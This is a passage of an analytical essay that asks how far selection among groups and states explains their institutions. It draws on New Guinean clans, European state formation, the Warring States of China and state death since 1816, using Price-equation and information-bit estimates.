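The Nuer took in many of the people they defeated. E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who lived among the Nuer in the 1930s, thought that people of Dinka descent made up at least half of most Nuer tribes. These people had become Nuer, marrying by Nuer rules and fighting on the Nuer side. Without this assimilation, the conquerors would have become half Dinka in custom as well as ancestry. Some Nuer who moved east, such as the eastern Jikany, formed separate tribes with much the same customs, so the expansion produced new groups as well as larger ones.

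The expansion therefore shows variation, inheritance and differential reproduction in less than a century. It is harder to tell which trait was selected. High bridewealth and wide-ranging descent groups spread together, so either could have spread only because it accompanied the other, and we can't separate them using a single expansion by one people. We also can't rule out luck, since a few early victories would have given the Nuer more cattle and more men whatever their customs were. If Kelly is right, families had demanded high bridewealth for their own reasons, and its usefulness in war was a by-product. Selection could still have spread the custom, but would not have shaped it for war.

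### The dispute over cultural group selection

Richerson and colleagues went well beyond New Guinea and argued that cultural group selection is essential to explaining why humans cooperate in large groups of strangers. The journal printed commentaries with their article, and many of the commentators were not convinced.

Pat Barclay and Daniel Krupp accept that the conditions for cultural group selection could be met but deny that the article shows it acting on any particular trait. The Price equation can always be used to attribute part of success to groups, whatever the actual cause. For example, a herd of fast deer will outlast a herd of slow deer simply because fast deer escape. In their view, selection acts on groups only when members share one fate because of something about the group, like the crew of a sinking battleship. They think such events are rare in human life.

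The clans meet half of this test. Most members of a beaten clan lived, so unlike the battleship's crew, they did not share one biological fate. But they lost their clan together, and if their children conformed to the new clan, the old customs disappeared too. The other half of the test is unmet because the New Guinea evidence does not show that some custom of the clan caused its defeat.

Max Krasnow and Andrew Delton complain that after thirty years the theory mostly accounts for things everyone already knew, such as that people have religions and punish each other. They think benefits to individuals can explain these, and that claiming group-level adaptation requires much stronger proof. Dorsa Amir, Matthew Jordan and David Rand agree that culture evolves but don't think this requires competition between groups. People may found or join an institution that makes everyone contribute simply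 because they expect to be better off under it.

Other objections are empirical. Shakti Lamba ran games with real money in fourteen villages of the Pahari Korwa, a people of central India, and found little sign that players copied the majority or the most successful players. They were less likely to copy the more generous strategies. In related studies, Pahari Korwa villages differed substantially in how much they cooperated, partly because of their size and the age and sex of their inhabitants. If cooperation depends on such circumstances, a village that splits from another need not cooperate to the same degree. Mace and Silva tested another part of the argument in Northern Ireland and found that exposure to conflict made people less helpful to the other side but no more helpful to their own.

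These results count less against customs that people enforce than against a culture of generosity that children simply absorb. The Turkana, herders in northern Kenya with no central leaders, mount cattle raids that average 315 men, most of them not close relatives. Richerson and colleagues describe how a man's peers punish him for cowardice. This gives him good reason to fight even if he would keep all the money in an experimenter's game. They therefore argue that group selection can favour rewards and penalties that make self-sacrifice unnecessary.

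Cristina Acedo-Carmona and Antoni Gomila report that in northern Ghana and in Oaxaca, Mexico, several ethnic groups have long lived side by side and kept their own identities, although some are richer and more respected than others. They take this as evidence against the prediction that competition leaves one culture dominant. It shows at least that a more successful group need not replace its neighbors. But at the rates seen in New Guinea, replacement would take centuries even with a decisive advantage, so a few generations of coexistence are weak evidence against the prediction. Carsten De Dreu and Daniel Balliet note that groups often settle competition by bargaining, and both cultures survive.

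Olivier Morin raises the most useful objection for a theory of states. Richerson and colleagues count three processes as cultural group selection: some groups die while others multiply, people move to more successful groups, and groups imitate successful ones. Morin argues that these have little in common. When American companies copied German research laboratories, they did so for their own profit, and no group had to die. This is horizontal copying, so even plentiful evidence that societies imitate success does not show that selection by death and replacement is strong.

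Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd defend the theory by arguing that it is compatible with explanations based on kinship, reciprocity or reputation. People can gain a good reputation through bravery in war, but in some societies they also gain it through funerary cannibalism, so something has to explain which standards spread. Competition between groups is a candidate. This is a reasonable answer to critics who treat any benefit to individuals as a refutation, but Richerson and colleagues concede that few studies have accurately estimated the strength of any of the three processes. The theory's founders also did not expect selection among tribes to be the whole explanation. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) noted that much conflict takes place inside tribes, and that people have managed to cooperate on a scale far larger than the tribe.

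The New Guinean rates therefore support minimal selection among clans much better than paradigm selection. A useful custom that already existed could have spread in this way, given several centuries, but nobody has traced a complex institution built up by round after round of clan deaths. Today's states are even less favourably placed, because they lack most of the features that gave selection a chance there:

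- frequent deaths, at a median of about one clan in six per generation
- survivors that regularly split and fill the places of the dead
- new members that mostly begin with the people and customs of a single parent
- many competitors of similar size, few of them with a powerful protector far away
- losers who scatter among their neighbours, so that their children grow up with other customs

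## Early modern Europe and ancient China, where conquest reduced the number of states

Europe in 1500 had some of the features that made selection possible among the clans of New Guinea. Wars were frequent, most political units were small, and the losers often disappeared. In 1975 the sociologist Charles Tilly estimated that Europe had about 500 more or less independent units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. Scholars who think states evolve by natural selection cite this case more often than any other.

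Tilly summed up the cause as "war made the state, and the state made war". As armies grew and guns became more expensive, rulers needed more taxes and soldiers, and they built permanent administrations to get them. Those who succeeded could fight again and take territory from their neighbours. This is known as the bellicist theory. If war removed the badly organised states, that was selection, but war could also have frightened the surviving governments into deliberately reorganising. The number of states would fall in either case, so the fall alone can't distinguish between them.

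Counts of European states are imprecise. Merchants and Mechanics' *The Emergence of European States* (2018) gives a range of 80 to 500 for 1490, depending on what counts as a state. Tilly's later work gives 200 for 1500 and 25 for 1918. Stuurman's *A Millennium of European State Formation* gives more than 1,000 polities around the year 1000.

### How the sovereign state displaced its rivals

In a 1994 article, the political scientist Hendrik Spruyt asked why one kind of state had outlasted the others. Wikisum's *Spruyt*, study notes that quote the article at length, describes two stages. In the first, the growth of trade had undermined feudal lordship, the empire and the church by the end of the fourteenth century, and three new forms of political organisation arose in response: the city-states of Italy, leagues of trading cities such as the Hansa in northern Europe, and sovereign territorial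 states such as France and England, where one ruler held final authority inside fixed borders. In the second, the territorial states displaced the other two.

Spruyt's main reason is that a sovereign could stop members from defecting. A king could make every province pay for a war, and could gradually impose one coinage and one set of weights. Leagues found this much harder. *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (Abramson 2017) gives two examples. When the Hansa fought Denmark in 1360, it could not compel all its cities to take part. The Swabian league of German towns raised more than 12,000 infantry in 1385, but three years later it lost the battle of Döffingen to a smaller force, partly because about forty commissioners had to agree on every manoeuvre.

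Spruyt's other reasons have less to do with selection. Rulers of territorial states preferred to deal with their own kind, because a king could commit his subjects to a treaty and everyone knew where his authority ended. People also left the leagues and city-states for territorial states, or copied their organisation. Wikisum's *Kahler*, notes on a 1999 chapter by Miles Kahler, classes only the advantage in war as pressure from the environment. Kahler also calls the first stage Lamarckian, meaning that the new forms arose as responses to the needs of the time and not as random variations. Spruyt's account is usually called evolutionary, but it leaves unclear how much selection contributed to the outcome.

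*Economic Foundations of the Territorial State System* (Acharya and Lee 2018) explains the state system without selection. It models the system as a cartel of rulers. By recognising one another's borders, rulers avoid competing for taxpayers and can keep taxes high, much as firms keep prices high by dividing up a market. Rulers could reach such an arrangement without any state ceasing to exist.

### Two readings of the same maps

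Abramson tested the bellicist theory on maps of every European state from 1100 to 1790. A unit counted as a state if it could tax, had its own executive and was not under foreign military occupation. Many members of the Holy Roman Empire qualified, although they were legally subject to the emperor.

The median state shrank from about 15,100 square kilometres in 1100 to about 290 in 1790, slightly smaller than Malta. If war favoured large states, it should have grown. The average area more than doubled between 1400 and 1790, from about 33,000 to 71,000 square kilometres, but a few very large states account for the increase. Small states also lasted longer. Among states that had already survived for a century, one at the 75th percentile of size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the 25th. This relationship between size and survival did not change with the "military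 revolution" of siege guns, drilled infantry and costly fortresses, which should have been fatal to small states. Historians date that revolution to somewhere between the mid-fifteenth and the late eighteenth century.

Abramson's explanation is that before mass conscription, money could buy soldiers, and small states were often rich. In the fifteenth century, Venice had 60% more revenue than France. In the belt of cities from the Low Countries through the Rhineland to northern Italy, the number of states kept rising after it levelled off elsewhere. Fragmentation might have caused towns to grow, rather than the reverse, so Abramson used random variation in the climate, which affected how many people a region could feed and, he assumes, affected its politics only through the growth of towns.

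*War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023) used the same maps but matched them with 346 wars between 1490 and 1790. It first measured how land was divided among states across the whole system, instead of counting states. The number of states fell only from 263 to 215, but the chance that two randomly chosen places in Europe belonged to the same state rose from 9% to 23%. Eleven states of equal size would give a 9% chance, and slightly more than four would give 23%. Both studies can be right, because Europe in 1790 had a handful of huge states and about two hundred small ones.

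The effect of a state's size on its survival depended on whether it was at war. Cederman and colleagues estimate that doubling a state's size raised its risk of disappearing by about 27% in peacetime, when many states ended through dynastic unions, but lowered it by about 8% in wartime. The same estimates imply that going to war multiplied the risk about thirteenfold for a state of 290 square kilometres and made no difference to one the size of the Republic of Ireland. Small states were fragile in war, but the states that fought most were much larger, which largely reconciles the two studies.

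The third test compared pairs of states over five-year periods, which gave more than three million observations. Larger states took land from smaller ones mostly during wars between them. States that had already gained land by war gained more in their next wars, and those that had lost land by war lost more. Peaceful gains had a much weaker effect.

Past war gains predicted new ones, which is good evidence that war drove territorial growth. It is weaker evidence of selection for any trait, because early success can lead to more success even when it began by luck. For example, suppose an urn starts with one red and one black ball, and each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same colour. After thousands of draws, one colour will often have a large and stable majority, although neither had an advantage at the start. The most demanding version of the test compares each pair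 of states only with itself at other times. Past war gains still predicted new ones in this version, but only about two-thirds as strongly. However, this comparison removes every lasting difference between the two states, including their institutions, so it cannot show whether better institutions decided who won.

States also grew peacefully. Prussia and Russia expanded mainly by war, but France gained somewhat more land peacefully than by fighting between 1490 and 1790, and the Habsburgs acquired much of their early territory by marriage. Philip Gorski and Vivek Sharma, whom Cederman and colleagues cite, attribute the falling number of states mainly to such dynastic mergers. In such mergers, which kingdom absorbed which depended heavily on who had a surviving son, so the process was drift, at least with respect to the kingdoms' institutions. But many royal marriages sealed peace treaties,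 so they partly reflected who had won the last war. Cederman and colleagues find little support for a strictly Darwinian process driven only by conquest and absorption.

### How much selection the deaths could supply

Europe's states varied in form, including kingdoms, republics, prince-bishoprics and leagues, and some outlasted others by centuries. But at least on Tilly's figures, new states mostly did not replace those that disappeared. The number of states fell by about 475, and the survivors took over the land.

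Only 25 of 500 states survived, or one in twenty, so selection can have contributed at most log₂(20), or about 4.3, bits, the unit Yudkowsky used for bankrupt firms. No type of state can increase its share more than twentyfold, even if every state of that type survives. A type that makes up 5% of states at the start can therefore become universal. Selection could also have made four independent yes-or-no features universal, if half the states had each feature in 1500.

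Selection reaches the maximum only if traits completely determine which states survive. Suppose that half the states of 1500 had salaried tax officials, and that 7.5% of those states survived, compared with 2.5% of the rest. Three-quarters of the survivors would then have such officials. The shift from a half to three-quarters amounts to 0.75 × log₂(1.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.5), or about 0.19 bits. Even a threefold advantage in survival would produce less than a twentieth of the maximum, because most states would have disappeared for reasons unrelated to tax officials.

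Other counts mostly give lower maximums:

| Count | States at start | States at end | Maximum selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilly's first estimate, 1500 to 1900 | 500 | 25 | 4.3 bits |
| Tilly's later estimate, 1500 to 1918 | 200 | 25 | 3.0 bits |
| Lowest figure for 1490, with Tilly's 25 | 80 | 25 | 1.7 bits |
| Abramson's maps, 1490 to 1790 | 263 | 215 | 0.3 bits |

The last row covers the three centuries that are supposed to show selection at its strongest. Its figure is net, so it leaves out states that disappeared and were replaced. Most of the fall in the number of states came after that period, much of it in clusters. In 1803 the Holy Roman Empire, under pressure from Napoleon, abolished about a hundred of its members in a single act, most of them church territories and self-governing cities. These abolitions were closer to one trial of church rule and city government than to a hundred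 separate trials.

A simpler objection to crediting elimination with the modern state is that elimination could not have created its institutions. The states of 1900 had general staffs, railway ministries and compulsory schools, which no state had in 1500. The survivors must have acquired them, and often we know how. Peter the Great westernised the Russian army after fighting the Swedes. Prussia adopted Sweden's practice of drawing on conquered provinces for resources, which had worked so well in the Thirty Years' War that Sweden hardly needed to raise taxes at home. Fear of defeat was a strong motive for such reforms, but they still belong in the transmission term of the Price equation.

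It is also unclear which features helped states survive. In *Elements in a Theory of State-Building*, Bakka (1996) compares two states he counts as successes, Prussia and the Netherlands, with two he counts as failures, Bavaria and Württemberg. Prussia was an absolute monarchy run by a bureaucracy, and the Netherlands was a republic run by representative assemblies, yet in about 1740 their armies were the same size relative to their populations. Bavaria also had an absolute ruler, but its assembly's standing committee still controlled taxation, and its army, which France paid for, never exceeded 20,000 men. Bakka concludes that success came from institutions that turned wealth into military power, whatever the constitution.

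That is plausible, but four cases are too few to rule out luck, and the difference between success and failure is small. Napoleon annexed the Netherlands in 1810, and it regained its independence in 1813 only when he was losing the war. Bavaria remained a kingdom with its own foreign policy until 1871.

### Whether conquest is a kind of reproduction

European states sometimes divided into new states, which were their offspring in a fairly literal sense. In 1255 two brothers divided the County of Nassau, in western Germany, along the river Lahn. One of the halves split into three in 1303. Abramson counts each part as a new state, and each inherited its ruling family, people and customs from the parent. If fitness is the number of successors, Nassau was fitter than France. But the new states were small, and by 1394 one of the three, Siegen, had conquered the other two.

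Many ruling families later adopted primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits everything. This kept states large and ended most births of new states. A custom that stops states from reproducing would normally die out, but primogeniture spread, partly because undivided states could absorb divided ones. Europe was therefore moving away from the conditions for paradigm selection during the period that theorists cite.

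A state that conquers its neighbour has grown, not reproduced, as noted earlier. But if we count places instead of states, conquest can reproduce institutions. When a victor installs its own laws and officials in a conquered province, one more place has those institutions and one fewer has the old ones. The number of places stays the same, so the process need not run out of members even as the number of states falls.

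In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013) built a simulation that works this way. They divided Africa, Europe and Asia into squares 100 kilometres across. Each of the 2,647 squares with farming starts as an independent polity. A list of ones and zeros records which "ultrasocial" institutions each square has. These are institutions, such as a professional bureaucracy, that help huge numbers of strangers cooperate. Because they take resources to maintain, the model makes them much easier to lose than to gain. If loss were twenty times as likely as gain and there were no wars, a square would have any given institution only about 5% of the time.

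War can reverse this. A polity's power increases with its number of squares multiplied by the average number of ultrasocial institutions per square, and defenders get a bonus for high ground. The attacker's chance of winning is its power minus the defender's, divided by the sum of the two. An attacker with a power of 3 beats a defender with a power of 1 half the time, and a weaker attacker never wins. The winner annexes one square, which may then take on the winner's whole list of institutions. This is more likely if the attacker has advanced military technology, such as chariots or cavalry, and less likely in mountains. The technology starts at the edge of the Eurasian steppe, where horse-riding nomads lived, and spreads outwards.

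Polities can also fall apart into single squares, especially if they are large and have few ultrasocial institutions. This rule means that states can reproduce, not just places. If an empire imposes its institutions on fifty squares and then collapses, it leaves fifty independent polities that start out with much the same institutions. New variation arises at random and the model runs for three thousand years, so it meets all of Lewontin's conditions over many rounds.

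Turchin and colleagues compared their model's results with historical maps of where large states existed between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. The model accounted for 65% of the variation. That fell to 48% without the effects of mountains, to 17% when military technology started in random places, and to 16% when technology made no difference to whether a conquered square took on the victor's institutions.

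The match is impressive for such a simple model, and is good evidence that large states formed where horse warfare arrived early. It is much weaker evidence that conquest copied institutions. The maps record the size of states, not how they were governed. The version that scored 16% still let conquerors impose their institutions, but regardless of technology, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of copying. The steppe could also have mattered in other ways, for instance if farmers united against nomads out of fear. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* reproduces much of the same history with a different model, based on the internal dynamics of agrarian states and on confederations of nomads.

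The model stops in 1500, and its central assumption fits the next three centuries of European history badly. Nearly all European states before the French Revolution were composites, in which newly added provinces kept much of their autonomy, often guaranteed by treaties of union. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* points out that people in a conquered province may still take up the victor's ways through marriage or migration. However, marriage and migration do little to spread a tax system. Direct rule from the capital became common only after 1789. Conquest could then copy institutions quite faithfully, but Europe had fewer and fewer states left to conquer.

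### The Warring States of China

If lost states are not replaced, a population of N states can supply at most log₂(N) bits before only one is left, or about nine bits for Tilly's 500 states. Europe was never reduced to a single state. Cederman and colleagues attribute this to the balance of power, in which threatened states arm themselves, copy their enemies' methods or form alliances, though they note that Napoleon and Hitler came close to uniting the continent by force.

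In ancient China, one state did conquer all the others. There were well over a hundred states in the eighth century BCE. By the later part of the Warring States period, which began in the fifth century BCE, seven large states dominated. Qin, in the far west, conquered the other six between 230 and 221 BCE. Going from seven states to one supplies at most 2.8 bits of information.

Qin owed much of its strength to deliberate reforms. From the 350s BCE its minister Shang Yang registered households, tied rank to success in battle and replaced local lords with appointed officials. He had come from Wei, a rival state that had already tried similar reforms, so copying between states also played a part. Qin was not the only state to reform, and war then helped decide which of the reformed states survived.

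After the conquest, Qin divided the whole country into districts under its own officials and imposed one script and one set of weights and measures. Its institutions had reproduced very successfully if we count the places that had them, but selection among states had stopped because only one state was left. A lone state's success is by definition the average, so the covariance in the Price equation is zero and any later change belongs to the transmission term. Rebels brought down the Qin dynasty within fifteen years. The Han dynasty replaced it, kept much of its administration, and changed the rest without a rival Chinese state to displace it. In 220 CE the Han empire broke into three states. Selection among them could begin again, but reducing three states to one could supply at most 1.6 bits of information.

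## The state system since 1816, in which states rarely die

Conquest reduced ancient China to a single state, but nothing similar has happened worldwide since the Napoleonic Wars. There are about three times as many states now as before 1945, and war has destroyed very few in the past eighty years. Political scientists have dated the beginning and end of every recognised state since 1816, so we can calculate their death rate and check which were most likely to die.

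### Counting the dead

The American political scientist Tanisha Fazal was the first to study the question systematically. In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), she defines state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state. A state can die through conquest or a long occupation, or peacefully, by merging with another state or breaking up. It does not die by losing a province or having a revolution. Iraq therefore died in 2003, when the United States occupied it, although its borders did not change.

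The death rate also depends on which political units count as states. Fazal's *State Death in the International System* (2004) relied on a widely used list of states. According to the Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership List Codebook* (2024), a political unit needed more than 500,000 people and diplomatic missions from both Britain and France to be on that list before 1920. After 1920, membership of the League of Nations or the United Nations was enough. A government driven from its territory stayed on the list as long as it kept 100,000 troops fighting. Belgium therefore stayed on the list through the First World War, when Germany occupied nearly all of it, but the Netherlands counted as having died in 1940, even though its government carried on in London.

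Fazal explains in *State Membership in the International System* that she thought this list too European for her 2007 book. She therefore also accepted a treaty of alliance, commerce or navigation with Britain or France as recognition, which added a number of polities.

Accounts of the article and the book both use the number 50, but for different things. Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, a set of study notes on the article, gives 50 deaths of every kind among 202 states, 35 of them violent. The political scientist Jason Sharman, in *War, Selection, and Micro-States* (2015), reads the book as showing that 50 of 206 states were conquered, only 15 of them permanently. The book's longer list added weakly recognised polities that colonial powers then took over, which helps to explain the extra violent deaths. The two totals are still close, perhaps because the article counts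 a restored state as a new case.

Fazal's own figure for restorations is lower than Sharman's. She writes that about half of the states that died violently later came back, which would leave about 25 permanent losses. The figures may differ because the two scholars define "the same state" differently. Burma, for example, could count as a restoration or as a new state, because it was a kingdom when Britain annexed it in 1886 and a republic when it became independent in 1948.

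### The death rate and the time to replace every state

By Fazal's figures, a state disappeared every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, when there were about a third as many states as now. If there were about 65 states, each had a 1 in 195 chance of dying in any given year. Over 129 years, that rate would remove 48% of the original states, which agrees well with the observation in Fazal's *State Death* (2007) that nearly half of the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist.

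Sharman puts the annual death rate of states below one in a thousand, and his count of permanent conquests gives the same result. If there were about 65 states at any one time from 1816 to 1945 and an average of 130 from then until 2000, the total is about 15,500 state-years (one state existing for one year). The fifteen permanent conquests in that period come to 0.97 per thousand state-years, and all fifty conquests come to 3.2.

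The time needed to replace the whole population once is the inverse of the death rate, provided that a new member takes each vacant place:

| Population and type of death | Deaths per 1,000 members per year | Years to replace the population once |
|---|---|---|
| British firms, 2023 | 110 | 9 |
| New Guinean clans, median rate | 6.7 | 150 |
| States, 1816 to 1945, all disappearances | 5.1 | 195 |
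| States, 1816 to 2000, all conquests | 3.2 | 310 |
| States, 1816 to 2000, permanent conquests | 0.97 | 1,030 |
| States since 1945, permanent conquests | 0.08 | 12,000 |

The last row is based on the assumption that South Vietnam, which North Vietnam took over in 1975, is the only recognised state since 1945 to permanently lose its independence to conquest. One death is too few to establish a rate, but even at a rate based on five deaths, replacing every state would take 2,400 years.

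Before 1945, states died almost as often as New Guinean clans. But when a clan broke up, a neighbour's offshoot could occupy its land, whereas many conquered states later returned to their old places. Conquest permanently removed 15 of 206 states in nearly two centuries, which allows at most log₂(206/191), or 0.11, bits of selection. Counting all fifty conquests as deaths raises the limit to 0.40 bits.

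These limits leave out peaceful deaths. *what's the difference?* (2022), a blog post that reproduces an article from Vox, quotes Fazal's finding that voluntary unifications and dissolutions are far more common than violent deaths. East Germany ceased to exist in 1990, after its voters had backed parties that wanted to join West Germany. It was not conquered, but it died largely because of its own institutions, as selection requires. The Soviet Union broke up into fifteen states in 1991, so measuring fitness by number of successors would, oddly, make it one of the fittest states of the century.

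Rendall points out that new states have also far outnumbered dead ones. Most of the new states emerged from colonial empires and did not replace a state that had failed.

### Whether weak states die

A low death rate makes selection slow, but selection could still work over a long enough period if the states that died had something in common. Realists would expect them to be weak or without allies. Fazal tested this with a Cox model, which estimates how much each characteristic multiplies the risk that a surviving state will die in a given year. She measured power with an index of national capabilities and recorded whether each state had an ally in each year.

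According to Knowt, a buffer state (one that lies between two rivals) was about 2.4 times as likely as other states to die violently and about 3.1 times as likely to die by any route. The period mattered even more, since the risk of violent death after 1945 was about 6% of the earlier risk. Neither power nor alliances made a clear difference to the risk of violent death. These results hold when the state deaths of the Second World War are excluded.

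Fazal argues that buffer states die because neither rival can trust the other to leave them alone. Both rivals might prefer the buffer to remain independent, but whichever waits could find the other's army on its border. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up Poland between 1772 and 1795 for roughly this reason. In 1791 Poland's government tried to save the country by adopting a constitution that strengthened the crown and the army. Russia invaded the next year. The reforms probably hastened Poland's death, because a stronger Poland was a more useful ally for another power.

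If location decides which states die, selection can do little to change what states are like, because a state cannot pass its location on to a successor somewhere else. Selection also could not rid the world of buffer states, which lie between rivals, because new rivalries put other states in that position.

The findings on power and alliances are weaker evidence. With 35 violent deaths, a moderate effect could easily go undetected. Endangered states also look for allies, so alliances could help states survive and still appear useless, much as people who take heart medicine can have more heart attacks than people who don't. The power index mainly measures size, so a small, well-run state scores lower than a large, badly run one. Fazal's result is therefore evidence against the idea that strong states outlive weak ones, but it is less informative about whether well-organised states outlive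 others of the same size.

In *How States Die*, Lemke (2025) studied many more deaths because he counted both recognised states and "territorial contenders", which control territory and people without diplomatic recognition. Somaliland is an example, and so are rebels who can keep a government out of part of its country. Even in this larger population, strength was unrelated to death, and winning conflicts was not associated with longer survival, though losing them raised the risk of death, as Kristian Skrede Gleditsch notes in a review of the book. He also questions Lemke's definition of death, which includes cases in which a contender takes over the government. Many people would call that a revolution. This definition raises turnover, but it often counts the death of a regime in a country that keeps its name, its borders and most of its officials.

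State deaths also cluster around the Franco-Prussian War and the two world wars. The legal scholar John Setear, whom Rendall quotes, asks whether neutral Switzerland and Sweden really conducted their foreign policies so much better than Belgium and Norway, which were also neutral but which Germany conquered in 1940. Germany overran about ten states between 1938 and 1941, which again is closer to one test of selection than to ten separate tests, and all of them were restored soon after it lost the war. Comparing the states of 1937 with those of 1946 would therefore show almost no selection, even though more states died in the years between than in any similar period of modern history.

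### Recognition as a trait

Recognition predicts survival much better than strength does. In *Anomaly and Commonplace in European Political Expansion* (1991), the sociologist David Strang found that recognised states almost never lost their sovereignty, whereas colonial powers took over 263 polities that lacked recognition. If we count all polities, these takeovers were one of the largest waves of extinction in modern times.

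Fazal found that even among polities with some form of recognition, some were safer than others. Commercial treaties gave little protection. Britain signed treaties with Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab, which many Indian rulers took as recognition of their statehood. But Britain never opened diplomatic missions there and later annexed all three. Countries in Latin America and the Middle East that hosted European consulates and embassies were more likely to survive.

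European governments may have recognised polities that were hard to conquer or had administrations they could deal with. Selection could then have acted on those traits, which would have helped the polities survive even without recognition. Ethiopia fits this account. It defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896, Italy then acknowledged its independence, and Britain and France sent missions the following year. But recognition did not stop Italy from conquering Ethiopia in 1936, and Ethiopia regained its independence in 1941 with the help of British troops.

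Causation may also run the other way. The governments that granted recognition also did the conquering, and a government that planned to annex a territory had good reason not to send an ambassador. Fazal writes that Britain's failure to open missions in Indian states was often a prelude to invasion. If so, the pattern in Strang's figures arose partly because colonial powers withheld recognition from places they already intended to seize. To separate the two explanations, we would need to compare polities of similar strength that gained or missed recognition for reasons unrelated to plans for conquest.

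New states also do not reliably inherit recognition from their parent states. Somaliland broke away from a recognised state in 1991 and has governed itself ever since, but very few governments recognise it. South Sudan seceded from Sudan in 2011 and joined the United Nations within a week. In both cases outsiders decided whether to recognise the new state, regardless of what it had inherited from its parent.

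### States without armies

States can survive for long periods without an army, which suggests that competition does not reliably punish weakness. About twenty states have no army today. Liechtenstein abolished its army in 1868 and remained independent through both world wars, although it borders Austria, which Germany absorbed in 1938. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948. When exiles with Nicaraguan support invaded in 1955, the Organization of American States intervened and the United States sold Costa Rica four fighter planes for a dollar each.

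Costa Rica's experience suggests that states without armies survive because other countries protect them, or because they are too small or badly placed to be worth taking. Realists can argue that having a protector is itself a successful strategy, and for some states it probably is, but it depends on the protector's interests. Most unarmed states also became independent after 1945, so they have never faced a period in which great powers regularly annexed small ones. Their survival shows that selection for military strength is weak now, but not that it was weak in 1800.

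### Whether the norm against conquest will last

Fazal attributes much of the fall in violent state deaths to a norm against conquest, a shared standard that no state may take another's territory by force. The League of Nations adopted the norm in 1919, most governments renounced war in the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, and the United Nations Charter restated the norm in 1945. By then the United States had completed its own expansion and had the power to enforce the norm. Fazal also mentions nuclear weapons, as well as trade, which lets a country buy resources it might once have seized.

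The norm also protects badly governed states. Fazal cites the political scientist Boaz Atzili, who argues that when borders are fixed, the rulers of weak states don't have to defend them. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could plunder his country partly because he did not need a strong army to keep his neighbours out. In an earlier century, a neighbour might have conquered Zaire, and its institutions might have disappeared.

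There is some doubt about how much the norm has reduced state death. *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), a chapter of Lemke's book, finds that death became less likely after 1945 for territorial contenders, to which the norm should not apply, but not for recognised states in the developing world. The decline Fazal found depends on including developed countries. It may mainly reflect that the European powers and Japan stopped conquering their neighbours, and the norm is one of several explanations for that change.

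The norm may also be older than it looks. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves*, finds that European states took no territory from one another's formal colonies between 1815 and 1914, though they fought eighteen wars within Europe and subjugated people elsewhere with great violence. These governments regarded one another, but not the people they colonised, as civilised. Goettlich concludes that states are more likely to change how they apply limits on conquest than to abandon them. But his evidence also suggests that long restraint can end quickly, since the restraint among colonial powers lasted ninety-nine years, longer than the present quiet period has so far, and ended within weeks in 1914.

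In 2022, Russia invaded Ukraine in an attempt to take over an entire recognised state, which had become very unusual. In *Conquest Is Back* (2025), Fazal warns that if Russia keeps part of Ukraine, and especially if other governments recognise the transfer, more states may be tempted to try conquest. In *Might Unmakes Right* (2025), Hathaway and Shapiro argue that President Donald Trump's threats to take territory by force are a further danger, because the United States had done so much to uphold the rule against it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says the prohibition on force has helped to prevent war between great powers and to discredit conquest, but that governments have always applied it selectively. The Cold War gives some grounds for optimism. In *Territorial conflicts on the world stage* (2025), Methfessel finds that annexations and secessions rarely succeeded in that period, and that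 the norm proved very robust.

Much of the conquest that worries these scholars would not kill any states. Dan Altman's *Taking Territory* (2026) draws on 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. According to the Dickey Center, the book shows that large conquests have become rarer since 1945, but that states still seize small areas and try to avoid war over them. Altman's *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) likewise found that attempts to take part of a state remained far more common than scholars had thought. A country that loses an island or a border district survives with its institutions intact, so the norm could weaken a good deal without strengthening selection. An invader may also end a state's independence without moving a border, by installing a puppet government.

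Even a return to the death rate of 1816 to 1945 would have modest effects. Roughly one of today's 195 or so states would die each year. If no new states formed, about 117 would be left after a century, and the deaths would have supplied at most 0.74 bits of selection, too little to settle even one yes-or-no feature. The real figure would probably be far lower, because the best predictor of state death in Fazal's data was whether a state lay between two rivals.

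## New states and the constitutions they copy

States now seldom die, but new ones appear often. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today. About two dozen of the later members, including Sweden, Japan and Switzerland, already existed in 1945, so the increase represents roughly 120 new states in eighty years. With an average of about 150 states over that period, this comes to ten births per 1,000 states per year, which is higher than the median death rate among the clans of New Guinea. Selection could therefore act through births even if no state died, provided that some kinds of state left more offspring than others and the offspring resembled their parents.

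Most of these states gained independence from colonial empires, including seventeen African countries in 1960 alone. A few seceded from a state that continued to exist, as Bangladesh did from Pakistan in 1971. Others formed when a state broke up completely, as Czechoslovakia did at the end of 1992.

Bangladesh has an obvious parent in Pakistan, but former colonies are harder to place. Britain drew Ghana's borders and set up its government, but the Asante kingdom had ruled much of the same land before. India's constitution of 1950 took much of its text from a 1935 act for the government of British India, so India inherited much from British India, which was very unlike Britain. Independence in such cases looks more like a colonial government continuing under new leaders than like a birth.

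If we count former colonies as offspring, Britain has had more than fifty since 1945, probably more than any other state. It had so many because it had conquered about a quarter of the world's land and then gave up nearly all of it. Hardly any of these new states acquired colonies of their own, so they did not inherit the trait that had given Britain so many offspring, and selection for that trait did not continue beyond one generation.

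### Comparing parents with their offspring

Biologists measure inheritance by plotting each offspring's value for some trait against its parent's and fitting a straight line. The slope of the line is

b = Cov(p, o) / Var(p)

where p is the parent's value and o the offspring's. For states, p might be the share of national income that the parent collected in taxes in the year of the birth, and o the share that the new state collected ten years later. The slope is 1 if a difference between two parents reappears in full among their offspring, and 0 if it disappears.

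For a yes-or-no trait, the slope is the difference between two percentages. Suppose that 80% of new states whose parents have an upper house of parliament set one up themselves, compared with 30% of other new states. The slope is then 0.5. Now suppose that 95% of new states adopt a bill of rights, whether or not their parents have one. Nearly every new state whose parent has a bill of rights also has one, but the slope is zero because new states whose parents lack one are just as likely to adopt it.

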